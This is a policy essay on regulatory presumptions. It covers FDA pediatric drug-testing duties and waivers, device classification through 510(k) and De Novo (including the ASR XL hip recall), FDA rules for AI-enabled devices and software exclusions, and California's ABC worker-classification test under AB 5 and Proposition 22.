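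## Rules requiring drugs to be tested in children

American drug law makes a company prove that a medicine works for the uses it claims. For decades a company could limit those claims to adults, and doctors could still prescribe the drug to children because the FDA does not control how doctors use drugs already on sale. Before 1997, more than 80% of approved drugs had no labelling information specific to children, according to the FDA's 2015–2020 report to Congress, *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*.

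Companies avoided pediatric trials because they are expensive, hard to recruit for and ethically difficult, as the court opinion *FDA Does Not Have The Authority to Require Pediatric Testing of Drugs* (Kennedy, 2002) explains. Many doctors therefore gave children a reduced adult dose. Scaling a dose by weight or body surface area can be far off because organs, metabolism and the immune system all change as a child grows, so some children got the wrong dose. Other doctors kept to older, less effective drugs that researchers had studied in children.

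Since 2003, a federal statute has presumed that companies will study new drugs in children unless the FDA agrees to excuse or delay the work. Congress and the FDA took about a decade to establish this presumption.

### A reward, then a rule

In 1992 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, told pediatricians that if a company applied only for adult uses, the agency was "stuck". Two years later the FDA required manufacturers to check whether their existing data supported pediatric labelling. A company without enough data only had to state on the label that the drug's safety and effectiveness in children had not been established.

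In 1997, Congress offered companies six extra months of market exclusivity, without generic competition, if they carried out pediatric studies that the FDA had requested. Companies could decline. The extra months were worth a lot for a best-selling drug but very little for one with small sales, and the FDA thought the scheme was "likely to leave many drugs, age groups, and indications unstudied".

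In 1998 the FDA issued the Pediatric Rule, which took effect in April 1999. The rule required a company with a new drug to study it in children for the same diseases the company claimed it treated in adults, unless the company could show that a waiver was appropriate. For drugs already on the market, the burden of proof stayed with the FDA, which had to show that poor labelling could put children at significant risk, and that either many children used the drug or it might be meaningfully better for them than existing treatments.

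### The rule in court

Drug manufacturers largely accepted the Pediatric Rule. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert challenged it, arguing that the FDA had no power to issue it.

The FDA relied on a statute requiring a drug to be safe and effective for the uses its label prescribes, recommends or suggests. Doctors routinely gave adult drugs to children, so the agency argued that an adult label "suggested" pediatric use, even if the label expressly disclaimed it. In October 2002 Judge Henry Kennedy rejected this reading, holding that a label does not suggest a use it disclaims and that the FDA's theory would have let the agency regulate every unapproved use that a manufacturer knew to be common.

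He also pointed out that Congress had renewed the exclusivity reward earlier that year, in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act, and provided public money for studies that companies declined to do. In his view, Congress had considered requiring pediatric studies and chosen incentives instead, so the FDA could not impose a requirement on its own. He accepted that the rule "may well be a better policy tool" than the one Congress had enacted.

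By December the Bush administration was backing legislation to restore the duty, as KFF Health News' *Bush Administration Says It Will Support Legislation to Enforce Pediatric Testing Rule* reported. Congress restored it in 2003 by passing the Pediatric Research Equity Act.

### How the duty works now

PolicyRisk's *Research Into Pediatric Uses for Drugs and Biological Products* reproduces the statute as it stood in April 2026. A company applying for approval of a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing regimen or route of administration must supply enough data to judge the drug's safety and effectiveness in every relevant pediatric age group, and to set a dose for each group in which it works. If the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in adults and children, the FDA can accept adult evidence of effectiveness, usually with some pediatric data, such as how quickly children's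 bodies clear the drug.

A company that wants to avoid or postpone the studies has three options.

| Option | Grounds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full waiver | Studies are impossible or highly impracticable; or evidence strongly suggests the drug would be ineffective or unsafe in all pediatric age groups; or it has no meaningful benefit over existing treatments for children and few children are likely to use it | No pediatric studies |
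| Partial waiver | Any of these grounds, applied to one age group; or reasonable attempts to make a formulation for that group have failed | No studies in that age group |
| Deferral | The drug is ready for adults before the pediatric studies are complete; or researchers should collect more safety or effectiveness data first; or there is another appropriate reason | Approval for adults now, pediatric studies by a set date |

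The FDA decides whether to grant a waiver or deferral after consulting an internal committee of pediatricians and other specialists. For a waiver, the company must certify that a ground applies and the FDA must find that it does, so the company bears the burden of persuasion. For a deferral, the company must also submit a study plan, a timeline and evidence that it will conduct the studies diligently. These negotiations start early, because the company normally has to submit its pediatric plan within 60 days of its meeting with the FDA after mid-stage trials.

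The statute uses "waiver" for two different things. A company can get a waiver by presenting strong evidence that its drug would harm children, which rebuts the assumption that pediatric trials are worth running, and the drug's label must then carry the warning. A company can also get one by showing only that trials are impracticable. This doesn't rebut the assumption, because children may still take the drug and their doctors still have to guess the dose.

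By the end of 2024, the FDA's main drug centre had granted 2,060 of the 2,443 waivers requested, according to *CDER Pediatric Waivers*. It recorded impracticability as a ground 1,669 times, evidence that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective 184 times, and lack of benefit combined with low expected use 194 times. Impracticability includes diseases that children hardly ever get, where there is little to learn, so the high approval rate does not show that the system mostly excuses companies from useful studies. The totals also combine full and partial waivers, so it is unclear how many drugs were exempted from pediatric study altogether.

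The FDA must publish these counts, along with yearly progress reports on deferred studies and any letters it sends to companies that miss their deadlines. The explanations for delays often give little detail. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, quote one stock reason, "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management". They also describe rolapitant, an anti-nausea drug for chemotherapy patients that the FDA approved in 2015 on condition of two pediatric studies. The agency modified the studies in 2019 and dropped them in 2020, without public explanation.

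### More information, years late

More than 900 drugs have gained pediatric labelling since 1997, including 281 products between July 2015 and June 2020. Some of them might have gained it without the reward or the duty. But over 80% of drugs once had no pediatric labelling, so the change is large, and Kessler's speech suggests that companies were not going to make it voluntarily.

The duty applies to fewer drugs than its wording suggests. Half of the drugs approved from 2015 through 2021 were exempt, according to the headline of Healio's *Half of newly approved drugs exempt from pediatric testing* (2024). McGonigle and colleagues found that 179 of the 552 novel drugs approved by the FDA's drug centre from 2011 to 2023 came with a requirement for pediatric studies after approval.

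Of 222 required studies whose original deadlines had passed by the end of 2024, companies completed 54 on time and 68 late, and had not completed the other 100. More than half of the studies received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years. Ten years after a drug's approval, companies should have completed 92% of the studies but had completed about 60%. Of the 117 drugs involved, 64 had gained pediatric information on their labels.

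The FDA's *Pediatric Study Progress* shows better results, with 481 studies complete by their due date and 341 still pending on that date, or 59% on time. That tally goes back to 2007 and covers more kinds of application. It probably also counts studies that met an extended deadline as on time, and extensions are common. By the end of 2023, the FDA had granted 777 of the 1,151 extensions that companies had requested, according to its *CDER Pediatric Study Deferrals and Deferral Extensions*. The original deadline is the more useful measure for a doctor treating a child.

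In an earlier study, Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) found much the same pattern among drugs approved from 2007 to 2014. About a third of the required studies were complete after a median of seven years.

Unfavourable results take longest to reach the label. McGonigle and colleagues found that a new pediatric approval took 5.7 years on average, while a statement that the drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took 8.3 years. The second group included only seven drugs, and the public data do not explain the delays. Still, a company can earn money from a pediatric approval and has little to gain from a warning.

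### Why companies finish late

Part of the trouble is that few children have any given disease, and researchers must recruit across several age groups. Deferral makes the trials harder still. Once a drug is on sale for adults, doctors can prescribe it to children, so parents have less reason to enter a child in a trial that might assign a placebo. The company also has less reason to complete the trial, because it is already earning revenue from the drug. The confirmatory trials that companies owe after an accelerated approval have the same weakness.

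The European Union has required pediatric studies since 2007 and has had similar delays. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* tracked medicines that EU regulators authorised for adults between 2010 and 2014. After a median of seven years, companies had completed 38% of the pediatric studies. Studies scheduled to finish after the adult authorisation were 89% less likely to be completed than those scheduled to finish before it. Companies probably schedule the harder studies for later, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

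American penalties were also weak. Under the 1998 rule, the FDA could ask a court for fines and, in rare cases, withdraw a drug's approval. The 2003 Act let the agency declare a drug misbranded, but barred it from withdrawing approval or seeking fines over a missing pediatric study. In practice, the FDA enforced the requirement by sending noncompliance letters. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) examined 137 studies required for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Sixty-five ran late, and the FDA sent letters about nine of them. Companies later completed two of those nine, and the other seven were still unfinished a median of 4.1 years after the letter.

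Congress lifted the bar on penalties for missed deadlines on 3 February 2026. Before imposing one, the FDA must send the company a letter, allow it 45 days to reply, and determine that it showed a lack of due diligence. The burden of proof therefore shifts from the company, which must justify a deferral at the start, to the FDA, which must establish fault before it can penalize a missed deadline. This may limit how often the agency uses the new power, because many causes of delay are outside a company's control or can be made to look that way. The FDA still cannot withdraw a drug's approval over a missed deadline.

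### The duty compared with the reward

The exclusivity reward continues alongside the duty to test drugs in children, so the two can be compared. According to the FDA, most pediatric labelling changes between 1998 and 2019 came from required studies. The agency cites this to argue that requirements "have driven, not impeded" the development of therapies for children.

From July 2015 to June 2020 the FDA issued 96 formal requests for pediatric studies, and companies accepted 92. This rate overstates how willing companies are to run such studies, because they often propose the studies themselves and negotiate the terms before the FDA makes a request. Drugs for which the reward, six months of exclusivity, would not cover the cost of the trials tend not to reach that stage.

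Under the reward, the FDA can request studies of a use that the company is not pursuing in adults, whereas the duty covers only the uses the company claims. The duty long had little force in cancer, and of 16 cancer drugs that gained pediatric labelling after the agency's 2016 report, four did so through studies under the reward and one through the duty. Neither the reward nor the duty leads to much testing of off-patent drugs, which have no exclusivity left to extend and usually no new application to trigger the duty. The National Institutes of Health funds some studies of these drugs, and ten had gained pediatric labelling this way by 2020.

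KEI (2023), an advocacy group, objects that companies receive the reward regardless of the results. I don't think that is a flaw in itself, because a well-run trial showing that a drug fails in children is useful to doctors, and rewarding only positive results would discourage companies from testing drugs they doubt will work.

The group's stronger complaint is that six more months of monopoly on a popular drug can cost the public far more than the trials cost the company.

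### Orphan status for children with common diseases

The 2003 Act exempts drugs for "orphan" uses, which generally means diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Congress created orphan status in 1983 to encourage companies to work on rare diseases, but under the Act it also gave them a way to avoid pediatric testing of drugs for common ones.

If a disease affected a million adults and 50,000 children, a company with a new treatment for the adults would normally have to study it in the children too. But it could ask the FDA to treat the children as a separate, rare population and grant orphan status for them alone. That status exempted the company from studying the drug in those children and did not itself require any trials. This is relabelling in the sense used here, because the drug, the disease and the patients stayed the same.

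Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, said that some developers had used such incentives "to avoid their obligations to study drugs in pediatric populations" (MedCity News). In December 2017, the agency proposed to stop granting orphan status for the pediatric part of a common disease, and it issued its final guidance in July 2018 (Mezher, *FDA Finalizes Guidance Closing Pediatric Study Loophole*, 2018). Companies that already had such a designation kept it (Loeb & Loeb, *FDA finalizes guidance to limit orphan drug designations for certain pediatric subpopulations*, 2018).

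Drugs for diseases that really are rare are still exempt, and the FDA wants Congress to remove the exemption. In 2019 the agency found that more than a third of the approved orphan uses relevant to children needed more pediatric information on the label. Of 127 uses with incomplete labelling, only 29 had studies under way or a formal request for them. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, replies that removing the exemption would weaken the incentive to develop orphan drugs and require studies that companies could not feasibly complete.

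The feasibility argument is weak because a company can already get a waiver by showing that too few children have the disease. The exemption only removes the need to show this. The incentive argument is stronger, since an extra obligation could make a marginal project unprofitable, and the FDA's labelling figures do not measure how many projects that would affect.

### Cancer drugs and the molecular target

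Cancer drugs avoided the testing requirement because it covered only the disease named in the application, and children almost never get prostate, breast or lung cancer. Companies could therefore obtain waivers or had no pediatric population to study. Of 78 adult cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2007 to 2017, only 17 received any pediatric labelling, according to *Pediatric Trials for Cancer Therapies With Targets Potentially Relevant to Pediatric Cancers* (2020).

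Many newer cancer drugs, however, act on a particular molecule, and the same molecule can drive different cancers in adults and children. The standard example is crizotinib, which blocks ALK, a protein that is abnormally active in some lung cancers. The EU authorised it for those cancers in 2012. The manufacturer had no duty to study it in children because European regulators grant "class waivers" covering all drugs for certain adult-only conditions, which then included lung cancer. Yet abnormal ALK also drives most childhood cases of anaplastic large-cell lymphoma. Researchers tested crizotinib in children anyway, and the FDA approved it for young patients with that lymphoma in 2021.

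The RACE for Children Act, which Congress passed in 2017, changed what triggers the American testing requirement. For applications submitted from 18 August 2020, a company with a new drug for an adult cancer must study it in children if the drug acts on a molecular target that the FDA considers substantially relevant to a pediatric cancer. Orphan drugs are not exempt. The FDA publishes a list of relevant targets and another of targets that qualify for an automatic waiver, but it can also require studies for a target on neither list. This trigger is much harder to avoid by relabelling, because a company chooses which disease to name in its application but cannot change the drug's molecular target without making a different drug.

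Companies responded with more plans for pediatric studies. Of the 38 agreed plans the FDA reviewed between August 2019 and March 2021, 21 included pediatric studies and 17 justified a full waiver. (The FDA's report also gives rounded percentages that reverse these proportions.) Most of the 21 would probably have received waivers under the old trigger. *Pediatric Cancer Studies* (2023), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 32 planned studies in the Act's first two years.

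The effect on trials is less clear. *The RACE Act and Pediatric Trials of Adult Cancer Drugs* compared 40 drugs from before the Act with 21 from after it. The median start of pediatric trials was around the time of approval for the earlier drugs and 2.8 years before approval for the later ones. But the share of drugs with any pediatric trial was 65% before the Act and 57% after, a difference that could easily be chance with so few drugs. The Act seems to have brought trials forward, which matters because companies often fail to finish trials they leave until after approval. It is still uncertain whether the Act has caused companies to test drugs in children that they otherwise would not have.

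Requiring more studies also increases competition for the same small number of patients. FDA officials and six of the 14 outside experts and organisations that GAO interviewed expected this to make recruitment harder. McGonigle and colleagues note that requirements are set without considering competing trials, and suggest giving priority to the studies that children need most.

Congress has nonetheless extended the approach. Under the February 2026 law, the required study may test a new cancer drug in combination with either a drug that is established in pediatric treatment and available as a generic, or a second targeted drug from the same company. This applies to applications from February 2029.

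## Medical devices that start in the highest risk class

Every new drug needs proof of safety and effectiveness. American law on medical devices covers everything from toothbrushes to pacemakers, so it sorts products by risk and demands full proof only in the top class. It applies a default-to-higher-risk presumption to new kinds of devices, which fall into the top class automatically until their makers get them reclassified. Almost all makers avoid that class. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that from 2008 to 2017 the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through a lighter route and approved 31 a year through the full procedure.

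### The three classes

Before 1976 the FDA generally did not review devices before they went on sale. The Medical Device Amendments of that year created three classes:

- Class I covers products such as tongue depressors. General controls are enough for these, meaning that the maker registers with the FDA, lists the device and follows good manufacturing practice.
- Class II covers products such as infusion pumps and powered wheelchairs. The FDA can add special controls, such as performance standards or a patient registry.
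- Class III covers devices that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk, such as implantable pacemakers, where nobody has enough information to show that lighter controls would do.

A Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The company must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with a clinical trial. The FDA has 180 days to decide but generally takes longer, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*. The trials are often weaker than those for drugs. Dubin and colleagues cite a finding that only 27% of the studies supporting approved cardiovascular devices were randomised.

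The FDA classified the devices already on sale in 1976 by type, with advice from expert panels. A later device with no equivalent on the market automatically goes into Class III. Its novelty triggers a presumption that it needs the strictest controls. A new kind of bandage therefore starts in the same class as a new kind of heart valve.

### The ways out

Most companies use a 510(k), a notice sent to the FDA at least 90 days before they plan to start selling. In it, the company argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs significantly, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Bench tests and a written comparison are often enough. *How Does Medical Device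 Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that the FDA cleared 90% of the 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices that it evaluated from 2003 to 2007.

A company without a predicate can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place the device in Class I or II. The company must show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Its evidence may include laboratory, software and animal tests as well as clinical studies. The FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)* explains that when Congress created this route in 1997, a company first had to submit a 510(k), have it rejected, and then make the De Novo request within 30 days. Since 2012 companies have been able to apply directly. The statute gives the FDA 120 days to decide, but the agency aims for 150. It grants a few dozen requests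 a year.

The fee for a De Novo request was over $162,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with about $24,000 for a 510(k), according to the Johner Institute's *De Novo Program of the FDA*. The Federal Register's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) notes that once the FDA grants the request, competitors can use the new device as a predicate. The first company therefore pays for evidence that its competitors can reuse, which gives companies a reason to look hard for a predicate, even a distant one, before making a De Novo request.

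The FDA can also reclassify a whole type of device, on its own initiative or at a company's request, when new information shows that different controls are appropriate. This can take decades. The 1976 law let some older Class III types use the 510(k) route until the FDA either required full approval or moved them to a lower class. In 1990 Congress told the agency to finish making these decisions. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine review commissioned by the FDA, reported that 25 types were still eligible for 510(k) clearance 21 years later.

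### What equivalence proves

In a De Novo request, the company challenges the presumed fact and has to show that the device is safe enough for lighter controls. In a 510(k), it challenges the trigger by showing that the device is not really new. Similarity to an earlier device, called the predicate, is good evidence of safety only if the predicate was safe, and often nobody had checked. The Institute of Medicine found that neither the FDA nor its panels had assessed the clinical safety of individual devices when they classified the types sold before 1976. Most predicates were either those old devices or later ones that the FDA had cleared by comparison with them.

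The Institute concluded that the 510(k) process could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as its standard was equivalence to any earlier cleared device. It recommended replacing the process and suggested a modified De Novo procedure as a possible model, although it found the existing De Novo procedure slow and difficult for everyone involved. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that the FDA and the device industry disagreed with the recommendation.

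The FDA's clearance of DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, shows what can go wrong. Metal-on-metal hips were one of the Class III types still eligible for the 510(k) route, and the FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. DePuy had matched different features of the implant to different predicates, though no earlier device had combined them (RAPS, *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers*, 2013). *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces those predicates, their predicates and so on through 95 devices and more than five decades, ending with three hips from before 1976. Their makers had long since discontinued them because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

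In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the ASR XL also had a high rate of repeat surgery. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a trial might have revealed the problem, since the problem appeared in the Australian data after nine months. The FDA began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal hips in 2016.

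Long chains of predicates are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and found a median of 33 ancestors each, spread over about seven generations. Small differences can add up over a chain of this length. If each comparison failed to detect a 5% increase in the failure rate, the rate would be 41% higher after seven generations.

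A device can remain a valid predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it, unless the FDA or a court has acted against it. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate. It also describes how loose readings of "intended use" have let the FDA clear heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established products.

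Whether a 510(k) really rebuts the presumption depends on how strongly the older device's record supports the new device's safety. If surgeons have used a bone screw for 20 years with good results, its record is strong evidence about a slightly longer version. The ASR XL's chain of predicates was closer to relabelling, because it let DePuy skip a clinical trial without providing evidence that the new combination of features was safe.

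### Recalls under each route

Critics of the 510(k) route often point to its share of serious recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* summarises a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through 510(k). However, most devices that the FDA reviews go through 510(k), so they would account for most recalls even if each were fairly safe.

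Dubin and colleagues compared recall rates instead. They followed 28,246 cleared devices and 310 approved ones for between two and 12 years.

| | Cleared through 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a recall in the most serious category | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Approved devices are riskier to begin with, and the FDA monitors them more closely, so these figures do not show that full approval makes devices more dangerous. The two kinds of device are also counted differently. The FDA treats later changes to an approved device as supplements to the original approval, so any recalls they cause count against the original device, while a significant change to a cleared device needs a new 510(k) and counts as another device. Neither study can show whether the cleared devices would have failed less often if companies had tested them in trials,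 which is what critics and defenders of 510(k) need to know.

The figures do support the main defence of the 510(k) route, that the great majority of cleared devices have caused no known serious harm. The Institute of Medicine also saw no public-health crisis, although it considered monitoring after sale too weak to support confident conclusions. Pilot (2011) argued in *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* that increasingly burdensome regulation was driving research abroad. The Institute found no data that could show whether the 510(k) process helps or hinders innovation.

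Suppose that 0.8% of cleared devices are dangerous, and that full approval would catch all of them. By the threshold formula from the first section, requiring full approval for every device would be worthwhile only if a missed risk did more than 124 times as much harm as a needless restriction. That may be true for implants, which surgeons can remove only by operating again, but it is much harder to believe for powered wheelchairs.

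### AI-enabled devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the list had 1,451 entries a year earlier and that none of the devices authorised by September 2026 used generative AI. Of the 1,430 listed devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) went through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

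The share is so high partly because one De Novo decision can open the 510(k) route to many later products. In 2018, for example, the FDA granted Apple's De Novo request for a watch app that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The agency placed the app in Class II, and other companies could then use it as a predicate.

A 510(k) does not require a company to test its software prospectively on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical studies for about half of the AI-enabled devices it examined. For another quarter, the companies stated that they had done none. Most of the studies used existing patient data, and only 2% were randomised trials.

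Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Recall rates may understate the problems with AI, since it could take years for anyone to notice that software misses slightly more tumours at one hospital than at another.

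### Software outside device law

Software that is not legally a device avoids all three classes. Whether it counts as one depends largely on the use its maker intends, much as a system's "intended purpose" matters under the EU's AI Act. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Another covers some software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients, known as clinical decision support. A company decides for itself whether its product qualifies and does not have to apply for either exclusion, although the FDA can later disagree.

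Decision-support software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as ECG sensors.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test reports and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients remains a device.
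4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued new guidance on both exclusions on 6 January 2026 and replaced the decision-support document with another version on 29 January. It did not seek public comment on the 6 January versions, which was unusual for changes of this size, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). They quote Makary, the FDA commissioner, as saying that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics had complained that the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support added conditions not in the statute.

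The main change for decision support concerns software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still considers such software a device, but it will not enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Companies do not have to apply for this treatment.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) now covers wearables that use non-invasive sensors to estimate values such as blood pressure, if their manufacturers make no medical claims. It requires validation of any values that resemble clinical ones, but accepts the manufacturer's own testing. The agency does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices, or whether those that are devices comply with the rules.

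In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands, for selling a blood-pressure feature without authorisation. WHOOP had argued that the feature was for wellness. Six months later, the new guidance included among its examples of acceptable wellness products a wristband that reports blood pressure to assess "activity and recovery".

### Three descriptions of heart-rhythm software

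Suppose a company has a program that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, from an ECG. If the company describes the program as a diagnostic, the program is a medical device. The company will probably need a 510(k), or a De Novo request if it cannot find a suitable predicate. It must also register with the FDA, follow the labelling and quality rules, and report malfunctions and injuries.

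Describing the same program as decision support for cardiologists does not change its status, because detecting an abnormal rhythm from an ECG trace fails the first condition. For the program to qualify, the company would have to remove that analysis. The program could instead take a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from the report of a Holter monitor (a portable heart recorder) and give the doctor a ranked list of treatments. The company should then explain the program's method, data and validation so that the doctor can check its recommendations.

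Even software that works only from written reports can still count as a device if the decision it supports is urgent. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a slide presentation, gives the example of a program that combines ECG reports with blood tests to identify possible heart attacks.

The original program cannot be a wellness product either, because the FDA specifically excludes devices that record and analyse ECGs. The company could switch to an optical sensor and show users their pulse rate during exercise, or the variation in their heartbeat as a measure of recovery. If a reading falls outside the range suitable for wellness use, the product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, but it must not name atrial fibrillation or describe the reading as abnormal.

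| Description | What the software can do | Who classifies it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Detect atrial fibrillation from an ECG | FDA | 510(k) or De Novo request, registration, labelling, quality system, incident reports |
| Decision support | Rank treatments for a doctor after a diagnosis | Company | No device duties if it meets all four conditions |
| Wellness feature | Show pulse rate or heartbeat variation for exercise and recovery | Company | No device duties that the FDA enforces, but the company must validate clinical-style values |

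The rule on ECG analysis, like the molecular-target rule for cancer drugs, is hard to avoid by relabelling because it depends on what the program analyses. The wellness exclusion depends much more on how the company describes its product. An optical sensor can pick up an irregular pulse whether the company advertises the product for atrial fibrillation or for recovery. A user who sees only a poor recovery score may decide to rest instead of seeing a doctor.

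## Workers presumed to be employees

How a company classifies its workers can also determine what it owes them. An American company that hires a driver as an employee must pay federal Social Security and payroll taxes, unemployment insurance and state employment taxes, as the California Supreme Court's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018) explains. It must also follow laws on minimum pay and working hours. If it hires the driver as an independent contractor instead, it avoids most of these costs. Dynamex, the courier company in that case, reclassified its California drivers from employees to contractors in 2004 to save money, and the drivers complained that they were still doing the same job.

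California, Spain and the European Union now presume that many workers whom companies call contractors are employees. A company can classify workers as contractors without prior approval, whereas a drug company needs an agency's approval before it can sell a drug. An inspector or a court may later overrule the classification, sometimes after years and at great expense.

### California's ABC test

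From 1989, California used the Borello test, named after the case that established it. Courts weighed nine factors, including the worker's skill, the method of payment and the nature of the hiring business, according to Proskauer's *California Abandons 30-Year-Old Test for Determining Independent-Contractor Status* (2018) and Farella Braun + Martel's *California Supreme Court Adopts New Independent Contractor Classification Test*. Strong evidence on some factors could make up for weak evidence on others.

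In *Dynamex*, the court replaced this with the ABC test for claims under California's wage orders, which set minimum pay and conditions. A worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these conditions:

- A: The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- B: The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

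The presumption applies to anyone who works for pay, and the company bears the burden of persuasion. The company must prove all three conditions, and strong evidence on two doesn't make up for failing on the third. If it had an 80% chance of proving each condition, and the three were independent, its chance of proving all of them would be only about 51%.

Condition B is especially hard for a platform to meet. A shop that hires a plumber to fix a leak can meet it easily, but a courier company's drivers provide the service the company sells. Rewriting the drivers' contracts does not change that, and condition A depends on how the work is done in practice as well as on the contract. Uber argued that its business was running a technology platform, so giving rides fell outside it. A California judge rejected the argument in August 2020.

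### Exemptions by statute and by ballot

Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), which California passed in September 2019, extended the ABC test to the state's labour and unemployment insurance codes. Because the presumption of employment applies to any paid work, it covers many people who really are in business for themselves. Legislators exempted particular occupations rather than loosen the test's three conditions. They amended the bill six times, and the Borello test again applied to workers under its exceptions, according to Littler's *AB 5 Update*. The National Law Review counted more than thirty exemptions in the bill. The number of exempt occupations eventually passed 100, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers.

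Individual companies don't have to provide evidence to get an exemption. An occupation's representatives only have to persuade the legislature once, and some of the distinctions are hard to defend. The California Globe, an outlet hostile to the law, points out that barbers and hair stylists can rent space in a salon as contractors, but manicurists no longer can. Nothing about misclassification obviously explains why manicurists need more protection. Newspaper carriers got their temporary exemption extended to 2030, while the one for construction trucking expired in 2025.

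AB 5 let the attorney general and some other public officials seek court orders against misclassification, and by the summer of 2020 they had obtained one against Uber and Lyft. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platform companies had not gotten an exemption from the legislature, and they then spent about $200 million campaigning for Proposition 22, which made app-based drivers contractors while giving them some narrower benefits, such as minimum earnings for time spent on a job. It passed that November with about 59% of the vote, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. App-based drivers, who had featured most in the debate over AB 5, were therefore outside its presumption within a year of the law taking effect.

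### What happened to employment

Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues (2024) estimated AB 5's effects on the occupations it still covered by comparing those occupations in California and other states, before and after the law. For example, if an occupation's employment fell by 2% elsewhere and 7% in California, they would attribute the extra five points to AB 5. The data came from a federal household survey covering 2011 to 2023, according to a presentation by Palagashvili (2024).

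Self-employment fell by 10.5% on average and total employment by 4.4%. Both falls were larger in occupations with more self-employed workers, as one would expect if the law caused them. The researchers found no robust evidence that traditional employment rose, so companies do not seem to have responded by hiring their contractors as employees.

The comparison assumes that California would otherwise have followed the same path as other states. But AB 5 took effect in January 2020, about two months before the pandemic shut much of the economy, and California's restrictions were stricter than many other states'. The two headline figures are also hard to reconcile. If only self-employment had changed, about 42% of the workers would have had to be self-employed for a 10.5% fall in self-employment to reduce total employment by 4.4%. Only around a tenth of American workers are self-employed. Averaging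 across very different occupations may explain some of the discrepancy, but much of the fall in total employment was probably among ordinary employees, whom the ABC test does not reclassify. Some of them may have lost work because their employers relied on contractors, but the pandemic is at least as plausible a cause.

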